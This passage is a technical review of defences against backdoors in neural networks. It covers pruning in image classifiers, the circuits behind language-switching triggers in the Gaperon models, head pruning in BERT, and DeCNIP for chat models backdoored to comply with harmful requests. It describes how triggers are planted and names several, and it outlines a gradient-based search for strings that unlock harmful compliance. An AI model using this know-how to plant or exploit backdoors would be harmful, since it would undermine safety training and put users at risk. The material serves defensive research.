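The increases are small, and some may not come from a returning backdoor. A classifier that gets 9% of images wrong and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes would put about 1% of triggered images in the attacker's class by accident. That could account for most of the BadNets figure, but not for the 5.6% to 7.6% in the last two rows. For those attacks, some of the trigger response must have survived in the remaining weights, and ordinary fine-tuning strengthened it. Fine-tuning after pruning,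 as Liu and colleagues advise, therefore carries some risk, but skipping it would leave the customer with the lower accuracy.

### How the methods compare

Each of these studies found its own method the best on average. Lin and colleagues also tested earlier defences on CIFAR-10, giving each one 5% of the dataset as clean data. Several did much worse than in their original studies:

| Defence | BadNets, original study | Blend, original study | BadNets, Lin and colleagues | Blend, Lin and colleagues | Average of eight attacks, Lin and colleagues |
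|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | – | – | 1.5% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Fine-pruning | – | – | 57.1% | 99.3% | 54.7% |
| Neural Cleanse | – | – | 1.3% | 99.9% | 27.2% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 84.9% | 36.5% |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 0.2% | 0.3% | 25.0% | 79.7% | 29.3% |
| Lin and colleagues' method | – | – | 1.3% | 2.6% | 2.2% |

(The figures are attack success rates after the defence. Neural Cleanse here repairs the network by retraining it, not by pruning.)

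On average, Adversarial Neuron Pruning did no better than fine-tuning alone. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning almost eliminated the attacks on Tiny ImageNet, but reduced clean accuracy from 56.2% to 32.2%. Studies disagree even about fine-pruning against BadNets on CIFAR-10, which left attack success anywhere from 3.0% in Zheng and colleagues' tests to 57.1% in Lin and colleagues'. Differences in settings probably explain much of the disagreement between studies. Lin and colleagues used recommended settings for the rival defences, whereas Li, Lyu and colleagues tuned several of them to perform best against different attacks. A customer can't do this tuning because they can't measure attack success.

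Researchers still use the older methods for comparison. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies fine-pruning and Adversarial Neuron Pruning to models that process both images and text, but only to the adapter, a small trainable part of each model. Adversarial Neuron Pruning still needed so much computing power on one model with 8 billion parameters that the researchers cut its clean data from 500 examples to 128. Researchers also continue to develop new pruning methods, such as the one in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025). Other recent defences rely more on modified fine-tuning, and *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) lists Lin and colleagues' method among them.

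A low attack success rate after repair may also give a false sense of safety. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports attempts to reactivate backdoors in repaired networks, including vision transformers, a newer kind of image classifier. Neither Adversarial Neuron Pruning nor Reconstructive Neuron Pruning reliably withstood these attempts. The researchers conclude that such defences suppress the backdoor without removing it.

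## A language model with a trigger planted during pretraining

The backdoored networks described so far mostly sort inputs into a few classes. A language model writes text, so its backdoor has to change what it writes. Researchers at Inria, a French public research institute, have traced this process from trigger to response in their own language models. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gaperon* how they trained French and English models of three sizes from scratch, on two to four trillion tokens of text, and planted two harmless triggers.

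Each trigger is three Latin words. After "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues an English text in French, and after "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum", it continues in German. For each trigger, the training text contained 25,600 English passages that switch to the corresponding language right after the Latin words, and the model saw each passage only once. On 1,000 new English documents, the French trigger's attack success rate was 91.2% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 98.9% in the 8-billion model and 99.3% in the 24-billion model. The German trigger's rate was at most 1.6 percentage points lower.

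Language switching is convenient to study because software can recognise the output language and the models are safe to publish. The models also write French without a trigger when the preceding text is French, so researchers can check whether the trigger uses the same parts of the model as ordinary French does. Three Inria studies from 2026 do this in different ways.

### Attention heads shared with ordinary French and German

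A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention part moves information between tokens. It consists of attention heads, each of which assigns a weight to every token so far and passes on a weighted average of information about them. The MLP contains neurons and works on each token separately. The 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total.

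A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so its output is almost never exactly zero. The definition of a clean-dormant unit therefore doesn't apply to heads, and researchers instead ask how much each head matters to a behaviour.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, measured this by activation patching, which means copying a component's output from one run of the model into another. They ran the model on English passages followed by the real trigger, and on the same passages followed by a fake trigger, a different Latin phrase with the same number of tokens. In the fake-trigger runs, they replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger. The head's effect is

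Δ = log p(y with the replacement) − log p(y without it),

where y is the first token of the passage's French or German continuation. A large Δ means that the head carries information that distinguishes the real trigger from a fake one.

They then looked for heads that encode the output language in ordinary text without triggers. To do this, they copied each head's average output on French or German passages into runs on English passages. For each language, they now had one list of the ten heads with the largest effects for the trigger and another of the ten with the largest effects for the language itself.

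To compare the lists, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number of different heads on either. Across the three model sizes and two languages, between three and six of the ten trigger heads were also language heads, giving an index from 0.18 (3/17) to 0.43 (6/14). In the 8-billion model, the lists shared five heads for French and six for German.

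Two lists of ten heads drawn at random from 1,024 would share about 0.1 heads on average, so chance does not explain the overlap. But some heads may strongly affect the next token in almost any task, and these would tend to appear on both lists. A comparison with the top heads for an unrelated behaviour would have been a stricter test than a comparison with random lists.

Lasnier and colleagues have other evidence that the shared heads serve the same function after the trigger as after ordinary text in the same language. In each model, they took the head with the strongest overlap and compared its average outputs in the two cases using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. Between French and German, it was closer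 to zero. Many of the same heads also encode Italian and Spanish, for which nobody planted a trigger, so the language heads aren't a by-product of the poisoning.

The researchers conclude that the triggers take over existing language components instead of forming new circuits. That conclusion may be too strong, because between four and seven of the ten trigger heads were not in the top ten for language. Some of them may rank just below it, but others could be specific to the trigger.

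The shared heads also aren't always necessary. When Lasnier and colleagues switched them off, the models became worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and after ordinary German. Predictions of French text barely changed in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that these models saw so much French in training that they have other ways to produce it. The evidence that a trigger depends on the shared heads therefore comes mainly from German.

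### From the Latin phrase to French words

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger layer by layer through the 8-billion-parameter model's residual stream, a list of 4,096 numbers that the model keeps for each token. Every attention block and MLP adds its output to this list, and later layers take the result as input. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to predict the next token.

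They scored each prediction by how much the model favoured a set of French tokens over a set of English ones. After the trigger, the median score was about 5.5. When they replaced the trigger's internal representation with random noise, it was about −0.9. They then restored one component at a time to its state in the triggered run and calculated

recovery = 100 × (restored − corrupted) / (triggered − corrupted).

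A component that raised the score from −0.9 to 2.3 would have a recovery of 50%.

Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the position of its last token. No single head recovers more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together recover 20% to 25%. Deleting heads one at a time would therefore reveal very little, much as deleting single units would if the digit network had many copies of unit A.

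These heads seem to assemble each Latin word first and then combine the words, mostly regardless of their order. Four of the five other word orders still worked at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, a complete reversal, worked 69.8% of the time. When the tokens were shuffled within and between words, the model favoured French on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the real trigger.

The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the residual stream at one layer and estimate whether the text is French or English. On ordinary French, the probes were right at every layer. On triggered prompts, they gave French a probability near zero through most of the middle and later layers, and close to 1 only at the last layer. But the trigger's signal was present at every layer tested, since corrupting the residual stream at the trigger's last token in any of those layers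 removed about 95% or more of the effect.

The probes may have missed it because they were trained to recognise French from 30 pairs of French and English sentences, and a triggered prompt contains no French. A model could track the language it has read separately from the language it is about to write, in which case the probes' output would be correct. An English prompt that asks for a French translation would have been a useful comparison, but Kulumba and colleagues did not include one.

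The researchers' own measurements give little support for their description of the hidden signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the direction that represents French. In layers 16 to 29, different pairs of sentences give inconsistent estimates of the French direction, so there is no stable direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. The finding that ordinary language probes miss a signal the backdoor needs doesn't depend on this interpretation.

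The MLP in the last layer has the largest effect of any component on producing French, with a recovery of about 62%. The attention part of layer 17 is next at 22%, but its effect varies widely between prompts, and the researchers could not establish what it does.

This result also helps explain why disabling the shared heads barely affected French. In the 8-billion-parameter model, most of the trigger heads that Lasnier and colleagues found are in the upper third of the network. If the last MLP produces most of the effect, these heads may carry information about the output language without being essential to the switch.

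Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the last MLP treats the trigger's signal and ordinary French alike. But they patched the whole MLP, which contains thousands of neurons. The patching results would look the same if most of those neurons produced ordinary French and a few responded only to the trigger's signal.

### Features that fire almost only on the trigger

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for smaller parts of the trigger's signal with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations x as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

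x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed list of numbers, each d is a fixed direction and each h is zero or positive. An item in the dictionary is called a feature, and h is its activation. Training pushes most activations to zero on any given token, in the hope that each feature will stand for something recognisable. The dictionaries for the 8-billion-parameter model had about 33,000 or 131,000 features.

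A feature can be silent on clean text even if every neuron it depends on is active. Suppose two neurons, P and Q, can each output up to 5 on clean text, but their outputs never add up to more than 5. The trigger makes both output 4. A feature with activation max(0, P + Q − 6) is zero on all clean text and 2 on the trigger. A search for silent neurons would miss both P and Q.

To find features specific to the trigger, the researchers compared 5,000 triggered prompts with 10,000 ordinary requests for translation and 100,000 documents from the training mixture, about 100 million tokens in all. They included the translation requests because a feature that simply means "write in French" should fire on those too. They scored each feature by two shares. Precision is the share of the feature's firings that came from triggered prompts, and recall is the share of triggered prompts on which it fired.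 The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

It is 1 only if the feature fires on every triggered prompt and never on the comparison text.

In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, many autoencoders had a feature with an F1 score close to 1. One residual-stream feature had a recall of 1.000 and a precision of 0.998 for the French trigger. With 5,000 triggered prompts, this implies about ten false firings in roughly 100 million tokens. That is much stronger evidence of silence on clean data than the average activations that Gu and colleagues published for the street-sign detector. The feature was also the best detector of the German trigger, so it may represent something the two Latin phrases share.

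The two triggers shared features more often in the larger model. Antoun and colleagues found features with an F1 score of at least 0.8 for both triggers in 13 of 27 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, but in none of the 10 layers they could compare in the smallest model.

### Detecting the trigger and controlling the response

A feature that detects the trigger may have no influence on what the model writes, so the researchers tested for influence in two ways. To ablate features, they replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, zeroed as many as ten of the most trigger-specific features, and counted how often the trigger still made the model switch languages. To steer the model, they added a feature's direction to its activations on clean English prompts and counted how often the model switched languages without the trigger. Each test used 100 prompts.

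The table gives the best results from layer 15 of the 8-billion model, for autoencoders trained on text with extra triggered examples:

| Trigger | Where the features are | Best F1 | Clean prompts switched by steering | Fall in triggered switching after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
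| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

(The figures in a row can come from different autoencoders.)

All three places contained nearly perfect detectors, but only the residual-stream features had much influence on the output. In one autoencoder, ablating these features reduced triggered switching from 82% to 3% for French and from 92% to 0% for German, and a single feature accounted for most of each drop.

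The comparison may understate the influence of attention and MLP features, because Antoun and colleagues tested them in this model only at layers 15 and 26. Kulumba and colleagues had found that heads in layers 3 to 7 assemble the French trigger and that the MLP in layer 31 produces most of the French. By layer 15, the signal is already in the residual stream, so removing what that layer's attention or MLP adds does not remove it. Features in the early heads or the last MLP might have had more influence.

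The features that steer the model may also differ from the ones that detect the trigger best. The researchers tried steering with up to ten features per autoencoder, and a feature needed an F1 score of only 0.05 to qualify. They did not identify the feature that produced the 89% result, which could be one that also fires on ordinary French.

In the residual stream after the last layer, the features look much more like ordinary language features. The best French feature there fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but its precision was only 19%, and the rest of its firings came from comparison text. It mainly promotes common French words. Steering with this layer's features almost never produced French, and ablating them did not stop the trigger. The researchers interpret these features as traces of a choice already made earlier in the network.

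### Autoencoders that never saw the trigger

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can only train an autoencoder on text without it. Antoun and colleagues approximated this by removing the triggers from the autoencoders' training data. Features that respond to the triggers still appeared. In layer 15, the best F1 score was 0.82 for French, in the attention part, and 0.91 for German, in the MLP. Both scores were about 0.95 when triggered examples made up 0.02% of the training data, and 1.00 when they made up 1%.

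These features are selective but probably not silent on clean inputs. If the French one fired on every triggered prompt, an F1 score of 0.82 would mean about 2,200 false firings in roughly 100 million tokens. With the same score, it could have fewer false firings only if it missed some triggered prompts. Perhaps it responds to a certain kind of Latin or to unusual names, since nothing in training had pushed it to respond specifically to the triggers.

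The residual-stream autoencoders gave a more puzzling result. Steering with one of their features switched 91% of clean prompts to French, and steering with another switched 93% to German. But the autoencoders could not represent the trigger's signal properly. When the researchers replaced the model's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions, before ablating anything, the triggers switched the output to French only 16% of the time and never to German. An ablation test would have been meaningless because the reconstructions had already stopped most or all of the switching.

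The autoencoders therefore learned how the model represents an output language but lost most of the signal that connects the trigger to it. In layer 26, the reconstructions preserved the backdoor better, and ablation reduced triggered switching from 75% to 39% for French and from 92% to 39% for German. The best French detector there had an F1 score of only 0.17, so the features that mattered often fired on clean text or missed most triggered prompts.

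The 93% for German also casts doubt on the researchers' suggestion that steering towards German failed in their main experiments because less than 1% of the model's training text was German. A single feature was enough to produce German here. The autoencoders in the main experiments may not have learned a suitable feature, or the selection by F1 score may have excluded it.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports a similar problem in a small chat model. Autoencoders trained on web text failed to isolate the direction that makes the model refuse requests, but autoencoders trained on chats did better. An auditor's autoencoder may also miss a trigger that was absent from its training text.

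Even the experiment that left triggers out of the autoencoders' training text was only partly blind, because the researchers still used triggered prompts to calculate the F1 scores and pick out the features. An auditor who had the same autoencoder but didn't know the trigger would have had tens of thousands of features to choose from.

### Dead features

An auditor might look for the trigger among an autoencoder's dead features, which never fire or fire extremely rarely. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), dead features can make up 10% to 50% of the dictionary in a poorly tuned autoencoder.

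Many dead features are accidents of the autoencoder's training and don't correspond to silent parts of the model. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that identical autoencoders had almost no dead features on the language model GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. A few unusually large activations in AlphaFold3 left many features unable to fire from the moment the autoencoder's weights were first set.

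Researchers could also miss a trigger feature by classifying it as dead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives a firing rate below 0.01% as an example threshold for dead features. The feature with about ten false firings in 100 million tokens would count as dead on clean text, even though it fired on every triggered prompt. Some training methods reset dead features so that they can learn something more common, which could erase a feature for a rare trigger.

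Antoun and colleagues tracked the number of dead features while training their autoencoders, but only to check that training was going well. They do not report whether any feature that was dead on trigger-free text fired on the triggers. Checking this would have directly tested whether an auditor should inspect features that never fire.

### Silent recognition, reused output

The Gaperon results suggest that the claim about dormant neurons may hold for recognising the trigger but not for producing the response. Ordinary text doesn't require the model to recognise the Latin phrase, so doing that may need parts that are otherwise silent. The response reuses working parts, because the model writes French all the time. Li, Jiang and Yi's image classifiers would fit the same description, since they had both backdoor filters and hybrid filters.

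The shared heads, their similar outputs, and the features after the last layer that also fire on ordinary French are fairly good evidence for reuse. The evidence for silent recognition is less direct. Some features fire almost exclusively on the triggers, but none of the three studies measured individual neurons, and the invented neurons P and Q show how active neurons can produce a silent feature. The early heads that assemble the trigger might do something similar for ordinary names and phrases. To settle this, researchers would need to compare each MLP neuron's highest activation on a large sample of clean text with its activation on triggered prompts.

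If the description is right, removing the recognition parts could disable a backdoor without damaging the abilities it uses. The ablation results for the residual stream are consistent with this, but the researchers selected the features using the trigger and measured only the language of the output, not its quality. Corrupting everything at the trigger's last token is too crude. When Kulumba and colleagues did this with random noise, the model produced repeated characters, fragments of code or other nonsense in 6 of 10 test cases.

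### Whether harmful backdoors work the same way

All three studies come from overlapping teams at one institute and examine one family of models. Kulumba and colleagues traced only the French trigger in one model, because their results for German were too noisy. Antoun and colleagues could not train reliable autoencoders for the 24-billion-parameter model.

The most important limitation may be the choice of behaviour. The models often write French without a trigger, so a trigger can easily make use of that ability. A backdoor that makes a model give dangerous instructions would have to use abilities that safety training normally suppresses. Lasnier and colleagues say the key open question is whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing circuits or need dedicated ones. Antoun and colleagues expect other backdoors to have the same division between recognising a trigger, carrying its signal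 and producing the response, but not necessarily in the same layers.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of reuse in harmful backdoors. The researchers planted backdoors in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models by fine-tuning them or editing their weights. One trigger made a model comply with harmful requests, and another made it give dangerous advice when the prompt mentioned a certain country. They then ran the original and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts and used publicly available autoencoders to see which features had changed most.

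In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of three backdoors. Suppressing one of them reduced compliance with harmful requests when the trigger was present by 98%, and amplifying it produced such compliance on 58% of clean prompts. Suppressing another reduced the dangerous advice by 81%, though the researchers had not used that backdoor to select the features. The researchers used ready-made autoencoders, so these had presumably learned the features from ordinary text. This suggests that the harmful responses use existing parts of the model.

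The results were weaker for a backdoor planted by editing weights, where suppressing any one of the five features reduced attack success by at most 42%. The method also can't rule out parts of the model dedicated to the backdoor, because a ready-made autoencoder was probably never trained on the trigger. The Gaperon experiments show that such an autoencoder can lose most of the signal that connects a trigger to its response.

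## Pruning backdoored BERT and chat models

Liu and colleagues pruned the units with the lowest average activation on clean inputs, but most language models don't use ReLU, so their units rarely output exactly zero. Researchers who prune these models therefore look for the parts used least on ordinary text, or for the parts that a trigger changes most. The two searches can find quite different parts of a model.

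### Silence without ReLU

Suppose unit A in the invented digit network used SiLU instead of ReLU:

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

On a clean image with a black corner, A's value before the activation function is −3, so A outputs about −0.14. A's outgoing weight is 20, so this lowers the score for "7" by 2.8. The trigger raises A's output to 0.73, which adds 14.6 to that score and still produces the false answer. A is still the entire backdoor, but deleting it now changes the scores on clean images. Fine-tuning on clean images can also correct A a little, because neither its output nor its slope is exactly zero.

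The correction may be larger than expected from the gradient's size. Adam, a common training algorithm, divides each weight's correction by the recent size of that weight's gradients. A gradient that is always small can therefore produce steps of ordinary size, unless it is always zero, in which case it produces no steps.

Many chat models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers:

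h = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

Here g and u are two separate lists of weights, and the first factor is called the gate. The output h is close to zero if either factor is, unless the other factor is large. For example, a gate of −0.14 and a second factor of 50 give an output of −7, so a neuron with a nearly closed gate isn't necessarily silent. The second factor can be positive or negative, so outputs can cancel in an average. The largest absolute output on clean text is therefore a better test of dormancy.

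### Dormant neurons in BERT

BERT is a language model that people usually fine-tune to classify text. Its neurons use GELU, a smooth function similar to SiLU. Two studies from 2021 tried pruning BERT's quietest neurons and reached opposite conclusions.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, planted triggers in BERT before a customer adapted it to any task. Each trigger, such as the symbol "≡", produced a fixed internal representation, which the customer's classifier then tended to map to one label. After the customer had fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the attack success rate was 100% for the positive label and 93% for the negative one. Pruning dormant neurons and fine-tuning again lowered these rates to 8.7% and 12.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.2% to 92.0%. Zhang and colleagues tried pruning between 10% and 60% of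 the neurons and picked the share that best combined resistance to the attack with clean accuracy, which a customer who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) tested a similar attack. Most triggers worked as well as before until 30% of the neurons were pruned, and by then clean accuracy had fallen from 98.35% to 89.45%. With half the neurons pruned, clean accuracy was 65% and two triggers still worked. The researchers don't mention fine-tuning the model after pruning. If they skipped it, that might explain the lower accuracy and perhaps some of the surviving triggers. The attacks also differed in their details, so the backdoors may have used different neurons.

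### Attention heads that wait for the trigger

The version of BERT in these experiments has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models via Head Pruning*, Zhao, Xu and Yuan (2024) found something comparable to silent neurons in these heads, although heads don't fall silent. They measured how unevenly each head divides its attention when it gathers information for the classification, using the variance of the attention weights. This variance is zero if the head attends equally to every token and 1/n if it attends to only one of n tokens.

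In a BERT backdoored with rare words such as "bb", one head in the last layer spread its attention almost evenly on clean text but concentrated it on the trigger in triggered text. The variance of its attention, which can be at most 1/256 (about 0.0039), was below 0.0005 on clean text and above 0.0035 on triggered text. Four other heads in the layer also gave "bb" over 90% of their attention, but one of them concentrated on the word "bad" in clean text, so a search for heads with low variance on clean text would miss it.

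Their defence, PURE, removes the heads with the lowest variance until clean accuracy falls below 85%, then fine-tunes the model with a penalty on concentrated attention. In one test, where the attacker had poisoned the same dataset the customer used, the rare-word attack still succeeded 100% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. PURE reduced its success rate to 14.6%. Pruning without the penalty left the rate at 46.5%, and the penalty without pruning reduced it to 14.3%. The penalty therefore accounted for most of the reduction in this test, although pruning mattered more against some stronger attacks.

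### Removing the heads with the smallest gradients

Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, compared six ways of choosing which heads to remove. One uses gradients:

1. Fine-tune the suspect BERT on clean data.
2. For each head, add up the size of the gradient of its key weights over all batches of clean data. The key weights help determine which tokens the head attends to.
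3. Remove the heads with the smallest totals, a few at a time, until accuracy on held-out clean data falls below 85%. Then restore the most important of the heads removed last.
4. Go back to the model as it was received, remove the chosen heads and fine-tune what remains.

A small total means that changing where the head attends would hardly affect the error on clean data. Training on clean data also corrects these heads' key weights the least, so the method fits the zero-gradient argument for fine-pruning. But a small gradient doesn't prove that a head is unused, because a head that already works well may also have one.

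Chapagain and colleagues tested two triggers that rewrite whole sentences. One makes the sentence begin with a subordinate clause, and the other puts it in the style of the Bible. Both are meant to make the model classify negative film reviews as positive, so attack success is the share of rewritten negative reviews that it classifies as positive. The table also includes Zhao and colleagues' results from applying three of the treatments to a BERT with no backdoor.

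| Treatment | Syntactic trigger, backdoored | Syntactic trigger, no backdoor | Style trigger, backdoored | Style trigger, no backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 41.7% | 25.5% | 35.4% | 17.8% |
| Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate | 33.4% | 25.4% | 28.2% | 19.5% |
| PURE | 34.5% | 30.3% | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| Removing heads by gradient | 31.7% | – | 30.3% | – |
| Removing heads by reinforcement learning | 35.5% | – | 28.1% | – |
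| Removing heads at random, several models combined | 37.5% | – | 32.3% | – |

The reinforcement-learning method usually removes the head with the lowest variance but sometimes removes one at random. Clean accuracy was between 91% and 93% in every backdoored case.

Removing attention heads chosen by gradient lowered the rate for the syntactic trigger by 10 points compared with fine-tuning alone, and the best method for the style trigger lowered that rate by 7. Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005, without removing any heads, lowered the rates almost as much. Results at the higher learning rate varied by nearly 4 points between runs, so the small advantage of pruning could be chance. Removing heads at random helped too, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from disturbing the model before retraining it.

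Chapagain and colleagues apparently reused Zhao and colleagues' results for fine-tuning and PURE, since the figures match to two decimal places. But Zhao and colleagues describe a test set of 872 sentences, whereas Chapagain and colleagues describe one of 6,730. If both descriptions are right, the methods were evaluated on different test sets, which also weakens the comparison.

### Errors that a clean model would also make

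Much of the remaining "attack success" is ordinary error that a model without a backdoor also makes. Rewriting a sentence can blur its meaning or make it unlike anything in the training data, and a clean BERT classified 25.5% of the syntactically rewritten negative reviews as positive. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, found the same rate. They recommend subtracting a clean model's rate from the backdoored model's.

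By that measure, fine-tuning alone left 16 points of the syntactic attack, and removing heads by gradient left 6. For the style trigger, fine-tuning left about 18 points and the best pruning method left 10. The remainders after pruning may still overstate the backdoor's effect, because removing heads can itself cause errors. PURE raised the clean model's rate for the syntactic trigger to 30.3%, about 4 points below the backdoored model's rate after PURE. If removing heads by gradient has a similar effect on a clean model, almost none of the 31.7% rate measured after it is due to the backdoor. Chapagain and colleagues did not report testing that method on a clean model.

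The baseline for the style trigger is less certain. Shen and colleagues found that a clean BERT gave the attacker's label to about 80% of reviews rewritten in the style of the Bible, while Zhao and colleagues found 17.8%. The two groups may have used different target labels or rewritten the reviews differently.

Chapagain and colleagues don't report how many heads they removed or whether those heads responded to the trigger, so their results don't show that the backdoor was in little-used heads. In the Gaperon models, Lasnier and colleagues found that trigger heads overlapped with heads that encode the output language, which a search for the least-used heads would probably spare. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) instead sorts heads into safe and suspicious ones by their importance and similarity, then retrains the heads.

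### Searching for a string that works like the trigger

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, tested a defence called DeCNIP on six chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They planted four backdoors, some by fine-tuning and others by editing weights directly. A backdoored model normally refuses harmful requests but complies when a trigger is present. The triggers were "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI", "Current year: 2024" and "cf".

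DeCNIP first looks for a string that has the same effect as the trigger. It doesn't need to find the original, since fragments often work too. In one Llama model, "Current year: 2024" succeeded on 33 of 50 harmful requests and "2024" alone on 27. The search works as follows:

1. Put three exclamation marks in front of a set of harmful requests.
2. Use gradients to find replacement tokens that would make the model's output more like its output on harmless requests.
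3. Try a batch of random replacements from that list, one token at a time, and keep the best string.
4. Repeat, and save any string that makes the model comply often enough.

The strings it found, such as "Lighting derived!", look meaningless but worked about as well as the real triggers. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, they succeeded 81.7% of the time on average, compared with 81.1% for the real triggers.

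An auditor would have more difficulty using this search. Li, Han and colleagues saved a string only if it reached 90% of the original trigger's success rate, which an auditor wouldn't know. The search is based on a method for making ordinary chat models comply with harmful requests, so finding a working string doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. It also needs harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse, so it would miss a trigger that only switched the output to French.

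### Neurons that the trigger excites

DeCNIP then compares average activations on harmful requests with the string and on ordinary prompts, which here means both harmless requests and harmful ones without the string. It calls a neuron a backdoor critical neuron if the two averages differ clearly. If N is the average on ordinary prompts and T is the average with the string, the main rule selects a neuron when

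N > 0, T > 0, T − N > η and (T − N)/N > λ.

A second rule selects neurons whose average changes sign:

N × T < 0 and |T − N| > η.

The threshold η is between 1 and 1.5, and λ is 0.25 or 0.5, depending on the model. Some invented values, with η = 1 and λ = 0.25, show what the rules select:

| Average on ordinary prompts | Average with the string | Selected by |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | Main rule |
| 0.01 | 2 | Main rule |
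| −0.5 | 1 | Sign rule |
| 0 | 10 | Neither |
| 6 | 2 | Neither |

The main rule selects neurons that are already active on ordinary prompts and become more active with the trigger, which is almost the reverse of what fine-pruning looks for. A tiny positive average on ordinary prompts is enough to qualify, but the rule excludes any neuron whose average is exactly zero, however strongly it responds to the trigger. The rules would therefore miss the original unit A.

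DeCNIP applies its main rule and its sign rule to two of the three sets of weights in each MLP, but only the main rule to the third, the gate. If a gate is negative on ordinary prompts and the trigger makes it positive, the main rule misses it. Such a gate is probably the closest thing in these models to a clean-dormant unit. The sign rule could still detect the trigger's effect elsewhere in the MLP, but only if the values there change enough.

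DeCNIP doesn't delete the selected neurons. It multiplies their weights by a damping factor, which is 0.1 in the main results, although the list of settings gives 0.01. It damps between 0.04% and 0.13% of the neurons, depending on the model and attack. Li, Han and colleagues also tried other factors on models with the "Discussing OpenAI" backdoor. Coding here is the share of programming problems that the model solves on its first attempt:

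| Model | Measure | No damping | Factor of 0.1 | Factor of 0 (deletion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Attack success | 86.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | Coding | 48.9% | 47.9% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 2 | Attack success | 26.5% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 2 | Coding | 60.4% | 57.4% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3 | Attack success | 78.5% | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3 | Coding | 81.0% | 79.3% | 0.9% |

Deleting about one neuron in a thousand almost completely destroyed the models' ability to write code. Deleting clean-dormant neurons would not have done this, so at least some of the selected neurons are essential for ordinary tasks. Damping the selected neurons by 90% instead stopped most of the attacks and preserved nearly all of the coding ability. This suggests that the backdoor depends on strong responses from these neurons, while much weaker responses are enough for ordinary tasks. The pattern resembles that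 of the invented unit that outputs 2 on a clean image and 10 on a triggered one.

### How DeCNIP compares with other defences

Li, Han and colleagues tested the defences on 712 harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful only if one classifier labelled the answer unsafe and another labelled it as following the request. The table gives averages over the four attacks. MT-Bench is a test of general conversation, scored out of 10.

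| Model | No defence | Safety fine-tuning | Removing heads by gradient | DeCNIP | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 82.4% | 54.1% | 28.0% | 9.4% | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 81.1% | 52.7% | 50.1% | 0.5% | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 30.0% | 2.1% | 13.4% | 4.4% | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 67.9% | 1.2% | 31.0% | 0.4% | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 64.6% | 3.1% | 33.0% | 2.1% | 7.3 | 7.1 |

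DeCNIP reduced average attack success by about 95%, and the models kept about 97% of their performance across tests of conversation, coding and everyday instructions. On the sixth model, a Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, it reduced attack success from 56.5% to 7.3%.

These rates are for the strings that DeCNIP found. With the original triggers, the average for the five smaller models was 2.5%. The study doesn't make clear whether the original triggers also helped to select the neurons in that test. If they didn't, the result is strong evidence that the strings and the original triggers use the same neurons.

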